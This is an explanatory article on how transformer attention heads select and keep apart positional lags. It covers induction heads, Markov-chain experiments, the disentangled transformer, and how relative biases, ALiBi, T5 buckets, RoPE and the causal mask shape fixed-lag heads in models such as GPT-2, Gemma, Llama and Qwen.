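# How attention heads represent multiple positional lags in transformer language models

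## What does it mean for an attention head to attend to a lag?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and predicts the next one. Most of its components work on one token at a time, but its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads read from tokens based on their content. At a pronoun, for instance, such a head may read from the noun that the pronoun stands for. Other heads read from tokens based mainly on their distance, such as the token just before the current one or the token three places back, whatever those tokens are. This distance is called a lag, and a head that concentrates on one or a few lags is called a fixed-lag head.

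Many predictions need more than one lag. To predict the word after "man bites", a model needs both of the last two words and their order. Researchers have worked out several ways a transformer could do this and have compared some of them with what training produces.

### How a head computes its output

Each position in the sequence has its own vector, a list of numbers. The vector starts as a code for the token at that position, and each layer adds its results to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself.

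A head uses these vectors in three roles, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out for beginners. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V.$$

The query represents a position as the one doing the reading. The key represents a position as a candidate for being read, and the value is the content that the head passes on. To score how strongly position $i$ should read from position $j$, the head compares the query of one with the key of the other:

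$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

This score is the attention logit. Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root stops the logits from growing so large that training suffers. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through one more learned matrix:

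$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so the mask sets every logit for a later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Apart from the mask, which is specific to models that process text left to right, the formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. That transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of length 64.

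The query and key matrices affect only the attention weights, while the value and output matrices affect only what the head moves. The choice of which tokens to read is therefore completely separable from the choice of what to move, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, a head always produces a weighted average of value vectors. It cannot subtract one token's value vector from another's, and it always has to read from some token.

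### Reading by distance

When position $i$ reads from position $j$, the lag is $\ell = i - j$. Lag 0 is the current token and lag 1 is the previous token. The word comes from statistics, and *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses it for the number of steps back that a random sequence depends on. The lags that a task or a model uses form its lag set, which is contiguous if it has no gaps, as in {1,2,3}, and non-contiguous otherwise, as in {1,3,4}.

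Suppose a head ignores content altogether, so that its logit for position $j$ is a number $b_\ell$ that depends only on the lag. (Supplying such numbers is the work of the position encoding.) The output then becomes a sum over lags:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{\ell=0}^{i-1} a_\ell\, v_{i-\ell}\Big) W_O, \qquad a_\ell = \frac{e^{b_\ell}}{\sum_{m=0}^{i-1} e^{b_m}}.$$

This is a weighted moving average of the value vectors. If nearly all the weight is on $\ell = 1$, the head is a previous-token head and its output is close to $v_{i-1}W_O$. The weights also change with $i$, because later positions have more candidates to attend to, but this hardly matters once a few lags dominate.

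A head can attend to a lag more or less sharply. If the logit for lag 1 exceeds all the others by 5, and the others are equal, the previous token gets about 94% of the weight at position 10 but only 13% at position 1,000, because there are 999 other tokens. Reaching 99% there takes an advantage of about 11.5. Theoretical constructions usually let the advantage grow without limit, so that the head attends to exactly one token. Trained heads can spread their attention over several tokens. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the relevant head in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two places back.

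### Selecting lags and keeping them apart

In a task with several lags, attention has to select the right lags, putting weight on them and little anywhere else. It also has to keep the lags apart, so that later layers can determine which token came from which lag. A head can select the lags perfectly and still fail completely to keep them apart.

A head with half its weight on lag 1 and half on lag 2 averages the value vectors of the previous two tokens. If those tokens are A followed by B, lag 1 holds B and lag 2 holds A. Swapping the tokens swaps their lags but leaves the average unchanged. The table compares this head with a pair of heads that attend to one lag each. It omits the output matrix, which makes no difference here.

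| Two preceding tokens | One head, equal weight on lags 1 and 2 | Two heads: lag 1, then lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A B | ½ v(A) + ½ v(B) | v(B), v(A) |
| B A | ½ v(A) + ½ v(B) | v(A), v(B) |
| A A | v(A) | v(A), v(A) |
| B B | v(B) | v(B), v(B) |

The loss of order information grows quickly with the number of lags. With ten possible tokens and three lags, there are 1,000 ordered contexts, but an equal average can take at most 220 distinct values, one for each combination of tokens regardless of order.

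The collision occurs only when the weights are equal and the value vectors depend on the token alone. Known constructions avoid it by changing one of these conditions or by using a separate head for each lag. The collision is harmless for some tasks. For example, if a task depends only on how often each token has appeared recently, an average is the right summary. Two heads fixed on lags 1 and 2 keep their tokens distinct, but they don't help with a task that needs lags 1 and 3, because neither attends to lag 3.

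### The induction head

The best-known circuit built on a fixed lag is the induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit makes B a more likely prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and its output makes the model more likely to predict the tokens it attends to (copying).

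It takes two heads in different layers to do this:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head writes into each position a copy of the token before it. The position holding B now also carries the information that A came before.
2. In the later layer, a matching head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the copies that the first head wrote. The logit is highest at the position of B, because the copy stored there is A. The head then reads the token at that position, B, and raises its probability.

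An induction head, which attends to the token B that followed an earlier A, cannot form in a single layer. In the first layer, the key at B's position depends only on B and its position, so it contains no information about the A before it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models. The induction head selects B by matching content, but a head in an earlier layer must first copy that content from A to B's position by attending at a fixed lag.

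If A has occurred several times, the matching head averages over all the tokens that followed it. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the earlier As were followed by B, C and B, so the circuit predicts B with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) tracks how this circuit forms in small two-layer transformers. Attention started out uniform, but by the end of training, each token in the first layer attended to the one before it, and the last token in the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences.

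### Markov chains as a test bed

Edelman and colleagues trained their models on Markov chains, as much of this research does. In an order-$k$ Markov chain, the next token is random, but its probabilities depend only on the last $k$ tokens:

$$P(X_{n+1} \mid X_1, \ldots, X_n) = P(X_{n+1} \mid X_{n-k+1}, \ldots, X_n).$$

A prediction that depends on the previous $k$ tokens depends on lags 1 to $k$, counting back from the token to be predicted. The starting point often causes confusion because the model makes its prediction at position $n$, and from there the same tokens sit at lags 0 to $k-1$. For a token already in the sequence, the two counts agree because its context lies at lags 1 to $k$ from the token itself. The first layer of an induction circuit has to read these lags.

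The next token can depend on only some of the lags up to $k$. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) allows any increasing list of lags, so a chain with lag set {1,3,4} is an order-4 chain in which the next token does not depend directly on the token two places back.

In a typical experiment, researchers draw new transition probabilities for every sequence. The model cannot memorize them and has to estimate them from the sequence in front of it. The natural estimate is the conditional $k$-gram: find every earlier place where the last $k$ tokens occurred, and count what came next. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, write it as

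$$\widehat{P}_k(x \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \frac{\#\{i : x_i = x \text{ and } (x_{i-k},\ldots,x_{i-1}) = (x_{n-k+1},\ldots,x_n)\}}{\#\{i : (x_{i-k},\ldots,x_{i-1}) = (x_{n-k+1},\ldots,x_n)\}},$$

where $i$ runs from $k+1$ to $n$. For $k = 1$ this is what the basic induction head computes. For larger $k$ the matching head has to compare $k$ tokens at once, which makes it an order-$k$ induction head.

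The sequence A B C B A D A B, with $k = 2$, shows why keeping lags apart matters here. The last two tokens are A B, which occurred once before, followed by C, so the conditional 2-gram predicts C with certainty. If the first layer stored only an equal average of lags 1 and 2, the averages at C and D would be identical, because C follows A B and D follows B A. A matching head that reads only these averages would have to give both positions the same logit, so it would split its prediction evenly between C and D.

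These sequences are useful because the best possible prediction can be computed. If the experimenter draws each row of transition probabilities independently from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way of generating random probabilities), that prediction has a simple formula. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which adds a constant to each of the counts behind the conditional $k$-gram before converting them to probabilities. The constant is 1 for the most common choice of Dirichlet distribution. In the example above, with an alphabet of A, B, C and D, the best prediction gives C a probability of two fifths and the other three tokens one fifth each. A prediction from the raw counts is more confident than a single observation can support, but its difference from the best prediction shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Researchers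 can therefore measure how far a trained model falls short of the best prediction, then check whether its attention weights match the mechanism that is supposed to produce it.

Chains of a fixed order $k$ are not fully realistic, because natural text has no fixed order. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion object that a chain with one fixed set of dependencies does not capture how the relationship between the same words changes with context.

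### The disentangled transformer

Checking a mechanism also requires identifying it in the weights. This is hard in ordinary transformers because each head adds its output to the residual stream, where it may overlap with everything already there. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen proposed appending each output to the vector instead of adding it, so that every head's contribution has its own block of coordinates.

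Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, turned this into the model that most of the theory now uses, the disentangled transformer. The starting vector consists of two blocks, each with a single 1 among zeros: one block marks which token it is and the other marks its position. Each layer then appends the outputs of its $m$ heads:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \big[\,h^{(\ell-1)},\ \text{attn}_1(h^{(\ell-1)}),\ \ldots,\ \text{attn}_m(h^{(\ell-1)})\,\big].$$

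Here $\ell$ numbers the layers. The model has no multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token separately in an ordinary transformer. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and the final output matrix absorbs the value matrices. Some later versions, such as the one in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), encode relative rather than absolute positions.

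Nichani and colleagues proved that these changes do not reduce expressive power relative to attention-only transformers. For any such transformer, there is a disentangled one with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence. The proof shows that each ordinary residual vector is a fixed linear function of the disentangled one, so the attention matrices can incorporate that function. The converse also holds, but the ordinary transformer needs a wide residual stream because each layer multiplies the length of the disentangled vector by one plus the layer's number of heads. With ten tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the length grows from 30 to 60 to 120 in two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that a disentangled model behaves like an ordinary one whose residual stream is so large that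 different contributions hardly overlap. The theorem is about what the two models can compute and does not show that training leads both to the same solution.

This format makes it possible to read what the model has learned directly from its weights. Nichani and colleagues trained a two-layer version on sequences of this size, in which each token depended on at most one earlier token. In the first layer's attention matrix, only the block relating positions to positions grew, and it came to encode which position depends on which. In the second layer's matrix, only the block comparing the current token with the copied tokens grew. These two blocks are the two halves of an induction head.

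A head can select several lags without keeping their tokens separate. In the 2026 construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, each first-layer head attends to one lag, and the vector at position $i$ becomes the list $(x_i, x_{i-1}, \ldots, x_{i-k})$, with one block per lag. If a single head with equal weights on lags 1 and 2 replaces these heads, the list shrinks to $x_i$ and one block containing $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i-1} + x_{i-2})$, which combines both tokens but doesn't preserve their order.

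## How does a position encoding let a head pick out one lag or several?

Without a position encoding, queries and keys in the first layer depend only on the tokens, so two copies of the same word get the same logit wherever they stand. A position encoding makes the logits depend on position, either by changing the queries and keys or by adding a term to the logits directly. Some encodings let a single head form any lag pattern, while others don't allow even a previous-token head unless the content of the tokens helps.

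### One free number per lag

The most flexible relative scheme adds a learned number $b_\ell$ to the logit for each lag $\ell$. This is a relative position bias, and D'Angelo and colleagues use it in their 2026 construction. It can produce any distribution over lags. If the wanted weights are $p_0, p_1, \ldots$ and sum to one, set each bias to the logarithm of its weight:

$$b_\ell = \ln p_\ell \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_\ell = \frac{e^{\ln p_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{\ln p_m}} = p_\ell.$$

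A head puts 70% of its attention on lag 1 and 30% on lag 3, for example, when the biases for those lags are about −0.36 and −1.20 and every other lag has a very low bias, such as −20. The chosen lags don't have to be adjacent. This split fails only at the start of a sequence. At the third position there is no token three places back, so nearly all the attention falls on lag 1.

A weight of exactly zero would need a bias of minus infinity. With finite biases, the leak that weakens a previous-token head in long sequences also affects heads with several lags. Suppose $k$ favored lags have a logit advantage of $b$ over all the others. Among $n$ positions, their combined share is

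$$\frac{k\,e^{b}}{k\,e^{b} + n - k}.$$

With an advantage of 10, the shares are:

| Positions | One favored lag | Two favored lags, each | Two favored lags, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 49% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 41% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 15% | 31% |

The two favored lags receive equal attention at every length, because the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference between their biases. Their combined share of attention shrinks as the length grows. To hold that share constant, their bias advantage over the other lags has to grow with the logarithm of the length, increasing by 4.6 when the length goes from 1,000 positions to 100,000.

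With an 18% share, the favored token still gets 22,000 times the weight of any other single token. The remaining 82% goes to a thin average over the rest of the text. Later layers may be able to pick out the favored token, depending on how strong that average is.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*) point out that the softmax denominator gains a term at every position, so the attention weights depend on absolute position even when the logits do not. The weights stabilize if the denominator levels off as more lags are added, but it keeps growing if all the unwanted lags share the same finite bias. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, they found that absolute position affected attention mostly within the first five tokens and very little after the first 25. But their main tests used texts of 256 tokens, which is much too short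 to reveal how much attention leaks to unwanted lags at 100,000 tokens.

### Absolute positions

An absolute encoding labels each position instead of each distance. In the disentangled transformer with one-hot positions, the attention matrix has a block $A$ that compares positions with positions, and it contributes exactly $A_{ij}$ to the logit when position $i$ reads from position $j$. Raising one diagonal of this block gives a fixed-lag head, and raising two diagonals gives a head with two lags. For lags 1 and 3 and five positions, the block is

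$$A = b\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each row is a position that reads. This is even more flexible than a relative bias, since every row can have its own pattern. The price is that training has to learn the same lag separately at every position, and positions beyond the training length have no entries.

Real models with absolute positions usually add a dense position vector $p_i$ to each token vector $e_i$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) expands the first-layer logit, leaving out the scaling factor, into four terms:

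$$e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

(Vectors are columns here.) Only the last term depends on position alone, and it plays the role of $A$. The two middle terms mix tokens with positions and can disturb the pattern. With queries of length 64, the last term has rank at most 64, but a single raised diagonal for 1,024 positions has rank 1,023, so a head can only approximate the diagonal. If the position vectors consist of sines and cosines, as in the original transformer, the natural approximation is a sum of waves that all peak at the chosen lag.

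Trained models do not necessarily build their previous-token heads this way. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,024 learned position vectors that lie along a helix. A previous-token head could match each point on the helix with the one before it. But averaging the vectors in groups of ten, so that ten positions in a row share one vector, leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged. Its main previous-token heads still find the previous token. They must be getting the precise information elsewhere, and it seems to come from the causal mask:

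1. Some heads in the early layers attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens. Because each position has a different set of earlier tokens, their outputs add a new position signal to the residual stream. This signal also forms a helix, but not the same one.
2. Heads in the third and fourth layers use the new signal to give higher logits to later positions. The mask removes everything after the current token. These heads also give a lower logit to tokens that resemble the current one, which takes the current token out of the running and leaves the previous token on top.
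3. A head in the fifth layer combines these rough signals into a sharp one. It gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined, compared with about twice as much for the rough heads.

Two interventions support this account. Blocking every fifth position from attending to the token before it in the first four layers disrupts the sharp head, even with the original position vectors intact. Averaging the new position signal in groups of ten badly damages a rough head in the third layer but does very little damage to the sharp one. The sharp head also has trouble when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the penalty for resembling the current token then falls on the previous token too.

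This trick works only for lag 1. It ranks tokens by recency and then eliminates the top one, which is the current token. A head for lag 2 would also have to eliminate the previous token, and it can't do that using resemblance to the current token.

### Fixed and shared biases

ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, also ranks tokens by recency. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced it to help models handle texts longer than the ones they trained on. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, so that $b_\ell = -m\ell$. The slope $m$ is set before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

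As *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) points out, softmax turns this straight line into an exponential decay. If content makes no difference and the text is long, the weights are

$$a_\ell = (1 - e^{-m})\,e^{-m\ell}.$$

The steepest head puts 39% of its attention on the current token, 24% on the previous one and 14% on the one before that. The flattest head spreads half of its attention over roughly the nearest 177 tokens.

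ALiBi's distance penalty always ranks a nearer lag higher, whatever the slope. Position alone therefore cannot select the set {1,3}, which skips lag 2, or produce a proper previous-token head, which must skip the current token. Content can override the penalty, for instance by lowering the logit of tokens that resemble the current one, as in GPT-2. ALiBi also largely avoids leaking attention to distant tokens. Its weights form a geometric series with a finite sum, so thousands of extra distant tokens hardly change the attention on the nearby ones.

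T5, a Google language model, learns its biases but makes some lags share them. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the model, describes 32 groups of lags whose ranges widen logarithmically up to a distance of 128. In a left-to-right model, lags 0 to 15 each have their own bias, so a head can form any pattern among them, with or without gaps. Lags 16, 17 and 18 share a bias, as do 19 and 20, and so on in mostly widening groups. By the standard formula, all lags from 113 onward share one bias. Position alone can't give lag 17 more than a third of the attention, because lags 16 and 18 always get the same bias. Later layers can reach some of these lags in steps. For example, two heads in successive layers, each attending at lag 10, can carry information 20 places forward.

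### RoPE: a sum of cosines

Most current open-weight models use RoPE, which adds no bias at all. It rotates the queries and keys before comparing them:

1. Split each query and key into pairs of coordinates, and treat each pair as an arrow in a plane.
2. At position $i$, rotate the arrow for pair $r$ by the angle $i\theta_r$. In the standard version, the frequencies $\theta_r$ run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000.
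3. Take the dot product of the rotated query and key as usual.

The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's arrow for pair $r$ starts at angle $\alpha_r$ and the key's at $\beta_r$. After rotation their angles are $\alpha_r + i\theta_r$ and $\beta_r + j\theta_r$, and the difference depends on the positions only through the lag $\ell = i - j$. Summing over all pairs gives the logit:

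$$b_\ell = \sum_r A_r \cos(\theta_r \ell + \varphi_r), \qquad A_r = \frac{|q_r|\,|k_r|}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \varphi_r = \alpha_r - \beta_r.$$

If the queries and keys are the same for every token, the amplitudes $A_r$ and phases $\varphi_r$ are constants, and RoPE acts as a relative position bias limited to the shapes these waves can form. Otherwise, the amplitudes and phases vary with the token, and the formula no longer describes a fixed pattern.

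Different tokens can have the same query. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads with strong attention at one short lag and found two ways this happens in the first layer. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the token vectors share a large component, which the query and key matrices pick out. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model adds large constant vectors to the queries and keys, and these outweigh the differences between tokens.

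With constant queries and keys, setting every phase to $\varphi_r = -\theta_r h$ places a peak at lag $h$, because all the cosines reach their maximum of 1 at $\ell = h$. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, use this idea to prove that for any nonzero query and any lag, some key makes the attention largest at exactly that lag. They offer this result as evidence against the common belief that RoPE is useful because it makes attention fade with distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes that RoPE can create a positional bias without favoring either recent or early tokens.

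Making the peak sharp is harder. One step away from the peak, the contribution of frequency $\theta_r$ to the logit falls by only $A_r(1-\cos\theta_r)$. That is 46% of the amplitude for the fastest frequency, but half a percent for a frequency of 0.1. With 64 standard frequencies of amplitude 1 each, the peak has a logit of 64 and its neighbors have 62.1. A head can sharpen the peak by giving more amplitude to the fast frequencies, but these repeat quickly. Forty-four radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so a head for lag 1 that used only the fastest frequency would attend almost as strongly to lag 45. The head needs slower frequencies to lower the logits at such repeats, and when they don't lower them enough, it has extra peaks at unintended lags.

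According to Cheng and colleagues, the cosines of the frequencies should ideally add up to something close to a single pulse, high at one point and nearly flat everywhere else. They proved that if this holds and the token vectors share a common component, gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer produces a fixed-lag head. They also switched off the rotation for about a tenth of the frequencies at a time in the three large models. Attention at the favored lag fell most when these frequencies came from the highest third and least when they came from the lowest third.

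### Two peaks from the same waves

With a free bias, a second lag is no harder than the first. With RoPE it depends on which two lags they are. The obvious approach is to add the solution for lag $s$ to the solution for lag $t$, but for each frequency the two waves merge into one:

$$\cos\theta(\ell - s) + \cos\theta(\ell - t) = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta(t-s)}{2}\Big)\cos\theta\Big(\ell - \frac{s+t}{2}\Big).$$

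The result is a single wave centered halfway between the two lags. This works for lags 1 and 2 because the center is at 1.5, so both get the same logit, and with the fastest frequency the logits for lags 0 and 3 are much lower.

For lags 1 and 3, the center is lag 2, which the head should skip. The first factor on the right is then $2\cos\theta$, which is positive for every RoPE frequency because none exceeds 1 radian per token. Every wave therefore peaks at lag 2, so adding the two solutions gives lag 2 the highest score.

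A head can still favor lags 1 and 3 if some waves cancel others. One example uses the frequencies 1 and ½:

$$b_\ell = 3.08\cos\!\Big(\frac{\ell-2}{2}\Big) - \cos(\ell - 2).$$

At lags 0 to 5 the logits are 2.08, 2.16, 2.08, 2.16, 2.08 and 1.21. The peaks at lags 1 and 3 are in the right places but are only 0.08 higher than their neighbors, even though the amplitudes add up to 4.08. Raising that difference to 10 takes a total amplitude of about 495, compared with 22 for a single peak made from the fastest frequency. Choosing a better second frequency only reduces the total to about 450. These totals account only for the nearby lags. In the example, slightly higher peaks appear at lags 13 and 16, so the head would need still more waves to suppress them.

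Real heads seem unable to reach these amplitudes. In a Gemma 7B head that attends to the current token, Barbero and colleagues found no coordinate pair longer than 10 in the queries or keys. Gemma's queries have 256 coordinates, so each amplitude can be at most about 6. Only about a dozen of Gemma's frequencies are fast enough to help much.

Lags that are further apart are easier to pick out together. Once two lags differ by at least 7, some frequency can complete a whole number of turns between them and peak at both. Half of the frequencies can also peak at one lag and half at the other, which roughly halves the height of each peak. Extra peaks are again a risk, since a wave that peaks at lags 1 and 8 also peaks at 15 and 22. So for a single RoPE head with constant queries and keys, sets with a small gap, such as {1,3}, are the difficult ones.

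### What Barbero and colleagues proved

Barbero and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.3 that a head with RoPE can learn two single-lag patterns, the previous-token pattern and the diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself. By their definition, a head can learn the previous-token pattern if, for any fixed maximum length $N$ and any small $\epsilon$, some choice of weights gives the previous token more than $1-\epsilon$ of the attention at every position up to $N$. The definition for the diagonal pattern is the same, with the current token in place of the previous one.

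The proof starts with one frequency $g$. Give every position the same query $\psi$ and the same key, which is $\psi$ rotated by $g$. The rotation moves the peak from lag 0 to lag 1, and the weight on the previous token is

$$\alpha_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{\ell \neq 1} \exp\!\big(\|\psi\|^2\,[\cos(g(\ell-1)) - 1]\big)}.$$

The angle $g(\ell-1)$ is a multiple of $2\pi$ only when $\ell = 1$, so every bracket is negative. Making $\psi$ longer drives the sum toward zero and the weight toward one. For the diagonal pattern, the key is $\psi$.

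The theorem assumes that queries and keys don't depend on the tokens, that the sequence length is bounded and that the vectors can be as long as necessary. The last assumption matters a lot if there is only one frequency. With $g=1$, a distance of 710 tokens is almost exactly 113 full turns, so the corresponding bracket is about minus two billionths, and no realistic vector is long enough to make up for that. Real heads have many frequencies, which don't all come close to whole turns at the same distance, and Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B gets sharp patterns from vectors of moderate length.

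By their Proposition 5.2, a head without any position encoding can learn neither pattern. The counterexample is a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so the last position gives them identical logits. Each copy therefore gets less than half of the attention, so the head can't put nearly all of it on either the current or the previous token.

### Position from the causal mask

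The counterexample works only if the two copies have identical vectors, as they do in the first layer. Barbero and colleagues say that the result covers a head "operating in isolation" and not a sequence of heads. After one layer with a causal mask, the vectors can differ because the second copy can attend to one more token.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* shows how two layers can build a full position encoding. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all tokens so far, and its value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. Its output at position $t$ is therefore $1/t$, which a multilayer perceptron can convert to $t$. In the second layer, the query at position $t$ contains $(1, -t)$ and the key at position $i$ contains $(i, 1)$, so their dot product is $i - t$, which is minus the lag, the same linear penalty as in ALiBi.

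The perceptron can also write other functions of position, so a later head isn't limited to favoring recent tokens. If the perceptron adds $t^2$, the head can have the logit $-(\ell-h)^2$, which peaks at any chosen lag $h$. With powers up to $t^4$, the logit can be $-(\ell-1)^2(\ell-3)^2$, which peaks at lags 1 and 3 and dips at lag 2. In principle, then, the mask can replace any of the encodings. In practice these numbers become unmanageable, since the fourth power of position 1,000 is a trillion. Barbero and colleagues also see the proof as limited in practice because it relies on a perceptron that can approximate any function.

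Trained models pick up position from the mask, though perhaps not in this form. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a token's absolute position can be estimated from the internal vectors of models without position encodings, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found a simpler signal that needs no training. Neighboring positions average over almost the same tokens, so a single causal layer with random weights already makes their vectors more alike than those of distant positions. A later head could use this similarity to favor nearby tokens, but similarity alone does not sharply separate lag 2 from lag 3.

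The evidence on what these models do with the signal is mixed. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, small models trained without an encoding had attention patterns closest to those of models with T5's learned biases. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that models with sinusoidal positions or RoPE could learn to favor either end of a sequence, but models with only the mask learned to favor only the beginning. A general position encoding should have made both ends learnable. The mask probably gives models enough rough information about order for a previous-token head like those in GPT-2, but there is much less reason to expect it to produce a head that attends sharply to lag 3, or to lags 1 and 3 together.

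## Which fixed lags do heads in large language models attend to?

Trained language models have many fixed-lag heads, but most of them attend to the current or the previous token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes research from 2019 that found such heads in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Some BERT heads attend mostly to the current token, some to the previous token and some to the next one. Models that predict the next token can't have heads that attend to later tokens, because the causal mask blocks them.

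According to *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2*, most heads in GPT-2's first layer attend only to about the last 30 tokens, and one puts almost all of its attention on the last few. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found a similar range of scales in models trained on artificial grammars, where the effect of distance on attention varied by head and layer. But a head that favors nearby tokens doesn't necessarily attend to specific lags.

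### A head that looks two tokens back

According to an exercise on the research site Transformer Circuits, small transformers often have several heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend to the token two back. They may not need one, since two previous-token heads in successive layers can carry information about a token two positions forward.

There is at least one exception, in a two-layer attention-only model that comes with the TransformerLens library. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, an undated blog post, describes a first-layer head that attends most to lag 2. With only position vectors as input, the head puts about 59% of its attention on lag 2, 28% on lag 1 and 10% on lag 3. Adding random tokens spreads its attention into something like a weighted average over the last five tokens. The model's previous-token head stays more concentrated, with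 only about 7% each on the current token and the token two back.

A companion post, *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, tests what the look-back-two head does. The model sees a sequence of the form A X B … C X D … A X, which should continue with B. The current token doesn't settle the matter, because X came before both B and D. The proposed circuit uses the token before X:

1. At B, the look-back-two head copies in A from two places back.
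2. At the final X, the previous-token head copies in A from one place back.
3. The induction head in the second layer matches the two copies, attends to B and raises its probability.

The model gives B a probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%. Moving A and C further back by adding more shared tokens after them reduces B's advantage over D. B's logit exceeds D's by 2.65 with one shared token, by 1.37 with two and by 0.32 with three. With four shared tokens, A is five places before B, and the model gives D a slightly higher probability than B.

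To find out which heads matter, the author changed the final A to C, which makes D the right answer, and then restored the original activity of one head at a time. With one shared token, both first-layer heads were important. With two or three, the look-back-two head was the most important in its layer.

This head also seems to lose track of order. In another test, the model saw A Y X followed by B, and C X followed by Y. It then had to continue Y A X, with A and Y swapped. It strongly preferred B, even though neither earlier X came right after Y A. The author doesn't consider the test conclusive, but the result is what one would expect from a head that averages the tokens it reads.

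### Counting heads at short lags

Cheng and colleagues looked for fixed lags in three much larger models, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a grid of attention weights, with one row for each reading position, steady attention at one lag forms a line parallel to the diagonal. They measure the strength of this line with the average slash score,

$$\bar a_\ell = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{N-\ell}\sum_{i=\ell+1}^{N}\alpha_{i,i-\ell}\right],$$

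where $N$ is the length of prompt $P$ and the expectation is an average over prompts. A head is slash-dominant at lag $\ell$ if this score reaches a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.1.

The prompts were 500 texts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, from LongBench v2, a benchmark of tasks with long documents. The calculation leaves out the first four positions because heads often attend heavily to the start of a text regardless of what it contains. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.001 at a short lag, so a score of 0.1 is far above chance, though far below the score of a head that attends only to that lag.

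The table gives the number of heads that pass at each lag, counted from their full list, with the highest score in parentheses.

| Lag | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 (1.00) | 61 (0.96) | 23 (1.00) |
| 1 | 39 (0.90) | 50 (0.56) | 86 (0.70) |
| 2 | 6 (0.30) | 7 (0.18) | 43 (0.30) |
| 3 | 2 (0.20) | 1 (0.16) | 8 (0.16) |
| 4 | 1 (0.10) | 1 (0.11) | 3 (0.17) |

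The counts fall quickly after lag 1, though more slowly in Qwen, and the scores fall too. Some heads give nearly all their attention to the current or previous token, but on ordinary text no head in these models gives more than about 30% to lag 2, or more than 20% to lag 3 or 4.

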